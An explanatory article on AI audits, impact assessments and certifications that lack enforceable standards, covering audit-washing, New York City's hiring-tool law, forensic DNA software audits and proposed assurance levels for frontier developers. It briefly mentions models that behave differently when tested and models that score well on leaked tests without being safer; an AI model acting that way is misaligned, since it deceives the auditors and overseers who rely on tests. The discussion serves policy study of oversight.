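# AI audits, impact assessments and certifications without enforceable legal standards

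## What audits, impact assessments and certificates are, and which rules they can lack

Companies and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank job applicants, select benefit claims for fraud checks and recommend news, among other uses that affect people who never chose the system. When those people ask who is responsible for the results, they are often pointed to a procedure in which an auditor examines the system, its owner writes an assessment of its likely effects, or a certifier vouches for its maker. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* described proposals of this kind from industry, state legislatures, Congress and the US executive branch. Such procedures often leave open which results are acceptable and what should happen after a bad one.

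An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated requirements, called criteria, that ends in a reported judgement. The company or agency under examination is the auditee. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) add in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the standards must be set in advance, so that nobody can fit them to the findings. An impact assessment is a document in which a developer or user of a system sets out its likely effects and planned safeguards, usually before use. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. Accreditation, which only some certifiers have, is a higher body's formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial.

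### One CV-screening tool, three procedures

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs, and a retailer interviews only the applicants whose scores clear a cut-off.

Before switching the tool on, the retailer's staff write an impact assessment. They note that the tool was trained on the CVs of past hires, most of them men, and that it may mark down applicants with career breaks. They promise that a recruiter will reread a sample of the rejected CVs. The assessment may be honest and useful, but it is a forecast by the party that wants to use the tool. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe such assessments in *Outsider Oversight* as broader and more open-ended than audits, and usually done by the assessed organisation itself.

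Six months later, an auditor examines the tool's logs. The tool passed 600 of the 2,000 men who applied (30%) and 420 of the 2,000 women (21%), so the women's pass rate was 0.70 of the men's. The tool fails the audit if the criterion requires every group's pass rate to be at least 0.80 of the highest group's, but it can pass if the criterion only requires the vendor to have a written policy on bias testing.

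A certifier visits the vendor, compares its management practices with a published standard and issues a certificate. If the standard covers how the vendor runs its business but not what its products do, the certificate can be accurate while women continue to pass at 0.70.

An audit is external if someone outside the organisation carries it out. Writers also sort audits into first-, second- and third-party ones, but they disagree about where a hired auditor belongs. Raji and colleagues count a non-profit that Facebook hired to study the platform's effects in Myanmar as a third party. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) calls an audit under contract to the auditee a second-party audit. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from a report's label who chose and paid the auditor.

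### Five links from examination to accountability

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses a definition from political science in which someone is accountable to a forum, such as a regulator or an electorate, if the forum can demand information, discuss it, pass judgement and impose a sanction. Kun holds that without a sanction there is no accountability. Applied to audits, impact assessments and certificates, this definition calls for five things: criteria, evidence, judgement, publication and consequence. Each has been missing from some real procedures. In the retailer's case, the five would be the 0.80 rule, the logs, the verdict that the tool fails, a report that applicants and regulators can read, and an order to fix the tool or stop using it.

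Google's privacy assessments lacked outside criteria. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, often settles privacy cases by requiring the company to obtain an assessment from an outside party. According to the German Marshall Fund paper, such an assessment measures a company against its own goals. Google's assessments suggested perfect compliance at a time when court rulings suggested that the company had broken federal wiretapping law. Requiring audits by law does not by itself solve this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo yearly audits, but the Global Network Initiative's *Ensuring Digital Services Act Audits Deliver on Their Promise*, written before the first round in August 2024, found the audit procedures under-developed.

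Audits can lack evidence because the audited company withholds it. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), auditors complained that companies cite trade secrets even to the auditors they hire, and that an auditor without access to the code may risk breaking computer-access laws. Evidence can also be missing because nobody collects the relevant data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested commercial face-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that, until outside researchers raised the issue, these tests missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

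An audit may include no judgement, or one that covers less than readers suppose. Goodman and Trehu read the Digital Services Act as requiring the auditor to verify that a platform has assessed its risks and that its safeguards match its own findings, but not to assess the risks afresh. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, examined nine government algorithms against a public framework in 2022 and reported that three met the requirements and six did not.

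HireVue, which sells AI hiring assessments, advertised that its product had passed a civil-rights audit, but anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement first. Because the report was not published, outsiders who doubted the audit's scope and independence could not easily check the company's claim against it.

Facebook's civil rights audit followed no predetermined standards, as Goodman and Trehu note, and nobody could require the company to act on its findings. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' 89-page final report, made public in July 2020, said that some of the company's decisions were serious setbacks for civil rights. The chief operating officer replied that Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of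 Change, said that the recommendations were only as good as the action Facebook took on them, and that without such action the audit was "a road map without a vehicle".

### Procedural and substantive duties

A procedural duty is a legal duty to carry out a step, such as testing or publishing, whatever the result. A substantive duty is a legal duty to reach or avoid a result, such as not discriminating or not releasing an unsafe model. Either kind is enforceable only if someone has the power, information and means to impose a consequence for a breach. A company may also follow a procedure voluntarily, as Facebook did, and can then narrow its scope or stop. Making the procedure mandatory removes that freedom but does not require any particular result, so a retailer required to audit its CV tool every year could report 0.70 each time and comply fully.

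Massachusetts has long had such a law, the Toxics Use Reduction Act. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace them through the plant, write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that firms do not have to carry out the plan and the public cannot read it.

| | Law limits the result | Law does not limit the result |
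|---|---|---|
| **Law requires a procedure** | US meat-safety rules of 1996: plants write and follow hazard plans, and must also meet limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* | Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act: firms must plan, but need not carry out the plan |
| **Law requires no procedure** | The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring by governments | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: voluntary guidance that sets no risk thresholds |

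New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools resembles the Massachusetts act because it requires a bias audit but sets no limit on the bias. A limit on results needs its own legal authority, as the meat rules show. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the Agriculture Department's powers, partly because they covered contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

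A legal limit on results also changes what an audit has to do. A 2021 bill in Washington, D.C., would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination in jobs, housing and credit, and required businesses to audit themselves yearly and report to the attorney general. Goodman and Trehu are generally wary of self-audits, but thought one might be enough here because civil rights law already defines a violation.

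### Rules on technology, on performance and on management

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulation by the stage of a firm's work it targets. Technology-based rules govern the firm's actions, such as which filter it must fit or which steps it must follow. Performance-based rules govern the firm's output, such as by setting a maximum level of emissions, and let the firm choose how to comply. Management-based rules govern the firm's planning by requiring it to identify its hazards, devise its own controls, monitor them and keep records, sometimes with an auditor checking.

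In their analysis, a performance rule works when the government can measure the harmful output cheaply. The government can prescribe a technology when firms resemble one another and their methods change slowly. They find the case for management rules strongest when outputs are hard to measure and firms are varied or fast-changing, because the other two options then work badly and firms know far more about their own hazards than inspectors do.

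A firm that knows more will not necessarily act on it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two steps. Planning costs C, and carrying out the plan brings the firm a payoff M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only by planning, so beforehand it has only an expectation, E(M). With no penalties, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is above zero. A regulator can add an expected penalty for not planning, P1, and another for planning and then doing nothing, P2. The firm will then carry out a plan at a loss as long as the loss is smaller than P2.

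If a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise expects nothing, its expected gain from planning, E(M), is $100,000, so it plans if planning costs less than that. Suppose the regulator then enforces whatever plans firms choose to make, and there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem costing $2 million to fix. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. An employer who must repair every fault that a voluntary audit finds has the same reason not to commission one. This is why Coglianese and Lazer want a duty to act on findings to come with at least some duty to plan openly.

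The Massachusetts act rests on the assumption that M is usually positive, so that firms need pressure to look for improvements but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, though the figure is self-reported and would include facilities that completed only a few of their projects. The assumption would be a poor one for meat, because illnesses are difficult to trace to a particular plant and a plant therefore gains too little from safety. The law on meat requires plants both to write a plan and to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer think this lack of incentive at both stages is probably the most common situation. In that situation, management rules succeed only if the government can detect breaches and penalize them enough to deter firms.

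AI seems well suited to the management approach. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that a general-purpose model has too many possible harmful outputs for a regulator to list. Simple prohibitions can also fail. If a law bans race as an input, a model may still learn to use postcodes to discriminate. Policymakers have largely taken the management approach. Although the EU AI Act bans some uses, it mainly requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, relied on similar measures. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and less foodborne illness after the hazard-plan rules. The second finding doesn't isolate the effect of the plans, since meat plants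 also faced inspectors and limits on bacteria.

Their argument is weaker for narrow tools, as they partly concede. A car's AI-assisted brakes, for example, can be tested in the same way as any other brakes. The CV-screening tool is more like the brakes than like a chatbot, since anyone with the logs can compute the 0.70 figure in an afternoon. Measuring whether the tool picks good workers is harder, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. But unequal pass rates are easy to measure, so difficulty of measurement is a poor reason not to set a limit on them.

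### From discrimination tests to audit-washing

Algorithm audits developed from field tests for discrimination. In such a test, two people who differ only in a trait such as ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how they are treated across many such pairs. Kun recounts that Christian Sandvig and co-authors proposed similar tests for algorithms in 2014. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Companies did not commission this kind of investigation, so they could not suppress the findings.

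Within a few years, companies were buying audits and large consultancies were advertising them. In 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, then head of machine-learning ethics at Twitter, told The Markup that as the field grew more lucrative, it needed standards for what an audit is. Chowdhury had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before release. The same year, the sociologist Mona Sloane wrote in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* that bias audits were promising in principle but deficient in current practice.

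In November 2022, Goodman and Trehu cited Sloane's article in warning of "audit-washing", which means using a weak audit to claim an assurance it does not support. They likened it to green-washing and ethics-washing. They mainly blamed vagueness, because laws and companies used "audit" for anything from a self-assessment to an independent investigation and seldom specified who does the audit, what it covers, why it is done and which standard applies. *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, a law-journal version of their paper, called it "fanciful" to expect algorithm audits to work like financial audits at that stage.

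The debate has since moved towards the developers of the most capable models. Illinois has passed a law that provides for auditing these developers against their own safety frameworks. Other proposals would create independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that a government designates or licenses. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in 2026 that a badly designed system of assessors could protect AI companies more than people.

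### Whether procedure can come first

Critics of audits without enforceable rules make two claims. The more modest is that audits are not enough. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring tools and concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own". The stronger claim is that a weak audit does harm because it gives the audited company something to show. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, faced legal action over how it had collected images of faces. During that time it advertised perfect accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test method, a result that, even if correct, had no bearing on the complaint.

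Others answer that nobody can yet write good limits for much of AI, and that regulators will learn to write them through procedures. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) praised "evidence-seeking policy", meaning measures that reveal what regulators need to know. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, wants evaluation methods to advance alongside longer-term standards. Its members would be subject to any limits that came later, but the position also has support outside industry. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York State's law on frontier models, argues that the legal duty to undergo assessment should precede the detailed criteria, because otherwise each would be delayed until the other exists.

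Financial auditing gives this view some support. England required company audits in the mid-nineteenth century, before auditors had uniform standards, training or a professional body. These developed slowly, however, and legislation drove much of the process. The United States required audited accounts from public companies only after the crash of 1929, and set up a body to oversee audit procedures only in 2002, after the Enron fraud. Financial auditors also came to face legal liability for what they missed.

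Much therefore depends on who receives the findings. The RAISE Act critique argues that they must reach someone with the expertise and authority to act, and objects to confidentiality agreements that could keep them from regulators. A procedure that sends its results to such a person can help lead to a rule. If the retailer's audit stays confidential under a nondisclosure agreement, the regulator learns nothing from it about CV-screening tools, however careful the auditor was.

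## What the auditor judges against and is allowed to see

If a regulator does receive the audit of the retailer's CV-screening tool, it still needs to know what the auditor judged the tool against and how much of the tool the auditor saw. Laws that call for AI audits have largely let the auditor and the client decide both.

### From an aim to a pass mark

A legislature may want hiring tools to treat women fairly, but an auditor can test for this only after somebody turns the aim into a requirement that two competent auditors would check in the same way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls an examination built on such requirements a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system complies with a law or similar framework. The auditor must be able to check each criterion with obtainable evidence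 and reach an unambiguous answer. Lam and colleagues also want public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and at least partial publication of the results. All of them work for BABL AI, a company that sells audits of this kind, so they know the practical problems but also gain if audits spread.

Their worked example is the set of criteria they use for New York City's law on hiring tools. To apply them to the retailer, someone must first decide what counts as a good outcome for an applicant. It could be clearing the cut-off, getting an interview or getting the job, and women may fare differently at each stage. The client has to justify both this choice and its cut-off, because either can change the result. If the retailer lowers the cut-off until 90% of the men and 81% of the women pass, the women's pass rate rises from 0.70 to 0.90 of the men's, although the tool scores every CV as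 before. The criteria therefore require the client to disclose every setting that a user can change, along with the settings behind the reported figures.

The auditor then checks whether chance could explain the gap. The criteria prescribe a z-test, which compares two proportions, for samples of 30 or more, and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the difference between 30% and 21% is about six and a half times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the tool had scored only 20 men and 20 women, and passed six men and four women, the ratio would be lower, at 0.67, but a tool that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that wide about seven times in ten.

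The criteria set a surprisingly lenient pass mark. If a group's impact ratio (its pass rate divided by that of the most favoured group) falls below 0.8, the client must justify why the group is at a disadvantage, so a ratio of 0.70 is not a failure in itself. The vendor could truthfully say that the tool learned from the CVs of past hires, who were mostly men. That explains the disadvantage without reducing it, and the auditor has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

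New York's law sets no limit, so Lam and colleagues had to choose one and decide its consequence. They also added requirements that the law does not contain. The client must put a person or committee in charge of bias risks, give them influence over changes to the product, and complete a risk assessment. Lam and colleagues admit that almost nothing stops competing auditors from leaving all of this out and offering an easier audit to win clients, and that an auditor who adopts stricter independence rules than the law demands takes a business risk.

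Most AI audits have no agreed scale of conclusions, so a reader who learns that a tool "passed" may not know whether it met a limit or its owner merely supplied the right documents. Financial auditors, by contrast, choose among four types of opinion with defined meanings, including the disclaimer, in which the auditor states that they are giving no opinion and explains why. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act must conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

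### Audits that met their standard

A published standard solves only part of this problem if it doesn't set a pass mark. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines such a standard in American criminal justice, where the audited software's results can help convict someone.

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA from crime scenes, especially mixtures from several people. An analyst enters the crime-scene sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA fits two accounts, one in which the suspect contributed and one in which an unknown person did instead. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases. A laboratory must run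 its own tests of such software before using it in casework. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits, though the laboratory is both the auditor and the user of the system.

The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences issued the standard for the tests, ASB 018, in 2020. Jin and colleagues infer from the standard's text and factsheet that the tests should establish which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, so that laboratories do not use it on the others. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated.

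The researchers found five audit reports in a public repository, totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's laboratory and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. All five concerned STRmix. The researchers extracted everything the standard says laboratories "shall" do and read each requirement as permissively as possible. For example, where a laboratory had to evaluate whether its test samples suited the software's intended use, they checked only whether the report claimed that the samples did. They then compared the standard's goals with the laboratories' practice at five stages, from the scope of the audit to its documentation.

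On this reading, all five reports complied. Yet none of them used the errors it had found to rule out any kind of sample.

Some of the tests also differed from real casework in ways that made the software look more accurate. Its results depend heavily on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors, but the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave it the true number, which no analyst knows in a real case. In one of the New York audits, which did use estimates, analysts counted too few people in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some of the true contributors. The report said that a trained analyst would notice and correct the odd results produced by certain other errors, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this.

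The reports also did not make clear what would have counted as failure. In Maryland's tests the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated what results it would accept. New York's earlier report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". To test whether repeated runs gave consistent answers, Maryland used one sample and New York's later audit used eight. Both could comply with the standard because it calls for "sufficient" studies without defining the word.

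Jin and colleagues trace much of this to the standard's verbs, which require laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors. A laboratory can "consider" that effect by checking whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls when the count is wrong, without measuring how often the answer becomes wrong. The standard also often does not specify who must do the work. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, the organisation behind STRmix, submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's audit.

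Five reports are a small sample, since the researchers think about a hundred exist. Only Maryland's claims to follow ASB 018, and three of the others are older than the standard. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did, and two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve such software. The study is therefore good evidence of what the standard's wording permits, but weak evidence of how often laboratories take advantage of it. If audits from before 2020 already satisfy the standard, it did not require those laboratories to change much.

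The researchers propose that the standard require each laboratory to write down the range of samples it intends to analyse and the performance it will accept, rather than set a single error rate for all laboratories. These statements would have to be specific enough for a test result to contradict. For example, a laboratory that had committed to a false negative rate below 5% could not later describe a rate of 16% as expected.

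Researchers who design AI audits rarely start from even a weak shared standard. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and reviewed 58 on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system interact with one another and with their surroundings. At most two of the 58 (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. The documents contained more than 28 approaches to auditing and 33 qualities to assess, and over half specified no role for an auditor. Some researchers claimed to audit a whole system but measured only the model inside it.

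The 5% figure does not describe AI audits in general. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in late 2024, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Auditors who work for paying clients may cite standards more often. But Lam and colleagues, who are such auditors, reported in 2024 that the criteria from independent standards bodies, including the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, were not yet widely adopted.

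### Fixed standards or a standing board

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that writing better standards would do harm unless a permanent body had the job of revising them.

Manheim and colleagues mainly argue that AI systems change faster than documents do. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and became able to take in and generate images, so a standard written for its first release would have missed much of what it later did. Outsiders can also change a system's risks. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which chained together several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this, because people assumed a text-only model could not do it.

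Fixed standards can also distort behaviour. If a rule caps bias at some figure and reducing bias costs money, companies have a reason to stop just below the cap. If a test becomes public, its contents may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then do well on the test without being any safer. When many organisations publish competing standards, none has the authority to withdraw an outdated one.

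Manheim and colleagues take accounting as their example. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board routinely issues guidance when a new kind of transaction raises a problem. An AI board would similarly set general principles, such as openness about how a developer trained a model, add minimum rules beneath them and adapt both as systems changed. Regulators, companies, auditors and the public would take part, and working groups would cover fields such as medicine.

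Under this proposal, auditors would establish facts, and regulators and legislators would decide what follows from them. A company whose debts exceed its assets can still pass a financial audit if its accounts disclose this. Manheim and colleagues nevertheless insist that auditors be able to report failure, including failures the company fixes during the audit. If a developer brings an unsafe system to the auditor and fixes only what the auditor finds, readers of the audit report need to know that the developer's own checks missed the problem.

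Part of this argument also supports the view that standards are premature. If tests go out of date within a year, a board may have no settled methods to choose from, and its early guidance could make weak tests look official. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They recommend a minimum depth of audit for developers of the most capable models and a deeper one for the leaders among them, but think it neither desirable nor realistic to prescribe much more at this stage.

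The objection is strong for dangerous capabilities, where testers are still working out what to measure, but much weaker for the CV-screening tool's pass rates. It also doesn't count against the kind of rule that Jin and colleagues want, because a developer can commit to a limit before a test even if nobody yet knows the right limit for the whole industry.

A board has a different weakness because its guidance would bind no one until a regulator or a contract adopted it. Manheim and colleagues accept this and concede that a board alone would not prevent companies from capturing the process. They worry that the developers' Frontier Model Forum could let companies keep control over the content of standards. But they also look to a coalition that includes those companies to push for the board, so the board's independence would depend heavily on who appointed its members.

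### Outputs, internals and documents

A precise criterion does not help an auditor who cannot check whether the system meets it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs of their own choosing and observe the outputs but cannot look inside the system. An auditor of the CV tool could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break and compare the scores.

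Cen and Alur reason that an auditor can learn how a finished model behaves only from the model itself. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and in how they treat women. The auditor may find few women in the training data, which is a warning, but cannot calculate the 0.70 ratio from that. Black-box tests also expose few trade secrets, and an auditor can repeat them after the vendor changes the model's design. Cen and Alur compare these tests to crash-testing a car.

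Black-box access, which lets an auditor see only a model's inputs and outputs, can reveal a fault without explaining its cause. Stephen Casper and co-authors argued that such access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Cen and Alur call it necessary but not always sufficient, and cite Casper's group for the point that an auditor who sees more of the inside may be better able to say how to correct a fault. A company can grant intermediate access by letting the auditor see the probabilities that the model assigns to different answers, or retrain the model on selected examples. With full access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, the auditor can examine every component.

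Company documents can reveal choices and intentions, which matter because much of US law considers intent when it assigns blame. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking News Feed posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify or drop it. The auditor would still have needed to observe the feed to know what users were seeing.

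Lam and colleagues' audits rely mainly on documents. The client tests its own tool and submits the evidence, and the auditor verifies it, for instance by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors are more impartial when they are not judging their own tests, but acknowledge that having auditors run the tests may protect better against rubber-stamping. That protection seems to matter more when the client also chooses the data, as it does here, even though it must justify the choice.

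How much evidence an auditor needs also depends on whether the auditor must prove a violation or the company must prove compliance. Cen and Alur express this as a statistical test. Let g(f) be the amount by which a system f exceeds the permitted limit, so that the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The auditor can presume that g(f) ≤ 0 and look for evidence strong enough to reject that presumption, or presume that g(f) > 0 and leave the company to provide the evidence against it. Either way, someone must also set a tolerance, meaning how often the auditor may reject a presumption that is true.

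Suppose the law allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between men's and women's pass rates. The full logs show a gap of nine points, with a margin of error of just under three points, so the tool breaks the rule. But suppose the vendor hands over only 40 records, in which six of 20 men and four of 20 women passed. The gap is now ten points, with a margin of error of about 27 points. These records can't rule out either compliance or a violation, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes a violation. The vendor therefore gains by withholding data under the first presumption and by supplying it under the second. If a law requires an audit but doesn't specify the presumption, it leaves open which incentive the vendor will have.

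### Four levels of assurance

Developers of the most capable models have far more to show an auditor, and more to hide, than a CV-screening vendor does. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for these developers, AAL-1 to AAL-4. A level expresses how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably see more demand for their work if companies adopted the scheme.

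At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The company provides black-box access to several versions, lets the auditor switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and shares a limited amount of internal information. The auditor tests for dangerous abilities but takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor might then report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

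An AAL-2 audit takes months and also covers how the company works. The auditor gets partial access to the internals of key models, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers receive, and checks whether models behave differently when they are being tested. The auditor can then assert that the company's test results are reliable and that the company followed its own release procedure.

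For AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model and may examine any decision. The auditor also compares the company's use of computing power with its declared training runs, and can then assert that the company has carried out no hidden run above an agreed size. The company is no longer allowed to pay the auditor.

AAL-4 is for readers who believe the company will cheat if it can. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and rely on logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They can assert that a company has kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried to evade them. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

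| Level | Rough cost | What the auditor can still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
| **AAL-2** | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3** | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
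| **AAL-4** | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the 2027 dates assumed significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers (meaning those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

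The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. A developer's main product may be well controlled while its staff use a riskier version internally. The developer may also store the model's weights insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards that protect the public service. Findings can also become outdated when the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit report to state the conditions its conclusions depend on, and they want those conclusions to lapse when the conditions change.

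Even with deeper access, auditors lack a standard for what counts as a pass. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge a company against regulations, industry best practice, and the company's own claims and safety policies. Where regulations set no limit and best practice is unsettled, the company's policy may be the only definite criterion. An auditor at AAL-2 could then confirm that a developer had followed its release procedure exactly, even if that procedure would let it release almost any model.

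All four levels also depend on the company giving the auditor access. If it refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company, as established practice in financial auditing allows. This would give the company a reason to produce its records.

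## New York's hiring-tool audits, where the law requires a measurement but sets no limit

New York City's law on hiring tools has no similar adverse inference. When an employer posts no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or doesn't use a tool the law covers. The City Council passed the law, known as Local Law 144, in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Several research teams and a state auditor have since examined the results.

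### Who must do what

The law's duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the companies that sell them software, according to the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which collects the law, its rules and official guidance. They apply when an employer uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, for a job tied to an office in the city. A tool meets this definition if it uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

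The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered only if it relies on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. An employer that gives the tool's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight can decide that the law does not apply.

A covered employer must have had an independent auditor examine the tool for bias within the past year. It must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool will assess. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

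The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has mostly waited for complaints. It asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, which is difficult for an applicant the employer never notified. The department deals only with missing audits and notices, and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

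### The impact ratio

For a tool that picks or classifies people, the auditor must calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward or receive a given classification. For a tool that scores people, the auditor must calculate the scoring rate, the share of a group whose scores are above the median for all applicants. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

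If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and an employer can answer a low ratio by showing that its method is related to the job and necessary for the business.

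Under Local Law 144, the employer only has to publish the 0.75. The City of New York confirms in its guidance that the law requires no specific action on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The rules include a sample audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. The example shows how to do the audit and includes no comment on the figure.

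### Why the median can hide bias

The city first proposed that auditors of scoring tools compare groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scored above the median. In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue that neither measure reliably detects bias, because each reduces a range of scores to a single point. They work for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits.

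Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from each of two groups, and their scores fall like this:

| Scores | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Next 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Bottom 100 | 50 | 50 |

Each group has 50 members above the median, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, none of them will be from group B.

Filippi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data. A recruitment company gave them scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates, and its cut-off of 50 points out of 100. For each model, they compared the ratios at that cut-off with the ratios at the median, by gender and by ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons. In three of them, at least one group's ratio fell below 0.8 at the cut-off while the median measure showed no problem. They had expected little difference because the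 cut-off was in the middle of the scale. An employer that interviews only a small top fraction of candidates uses a cut-off much further from the median.

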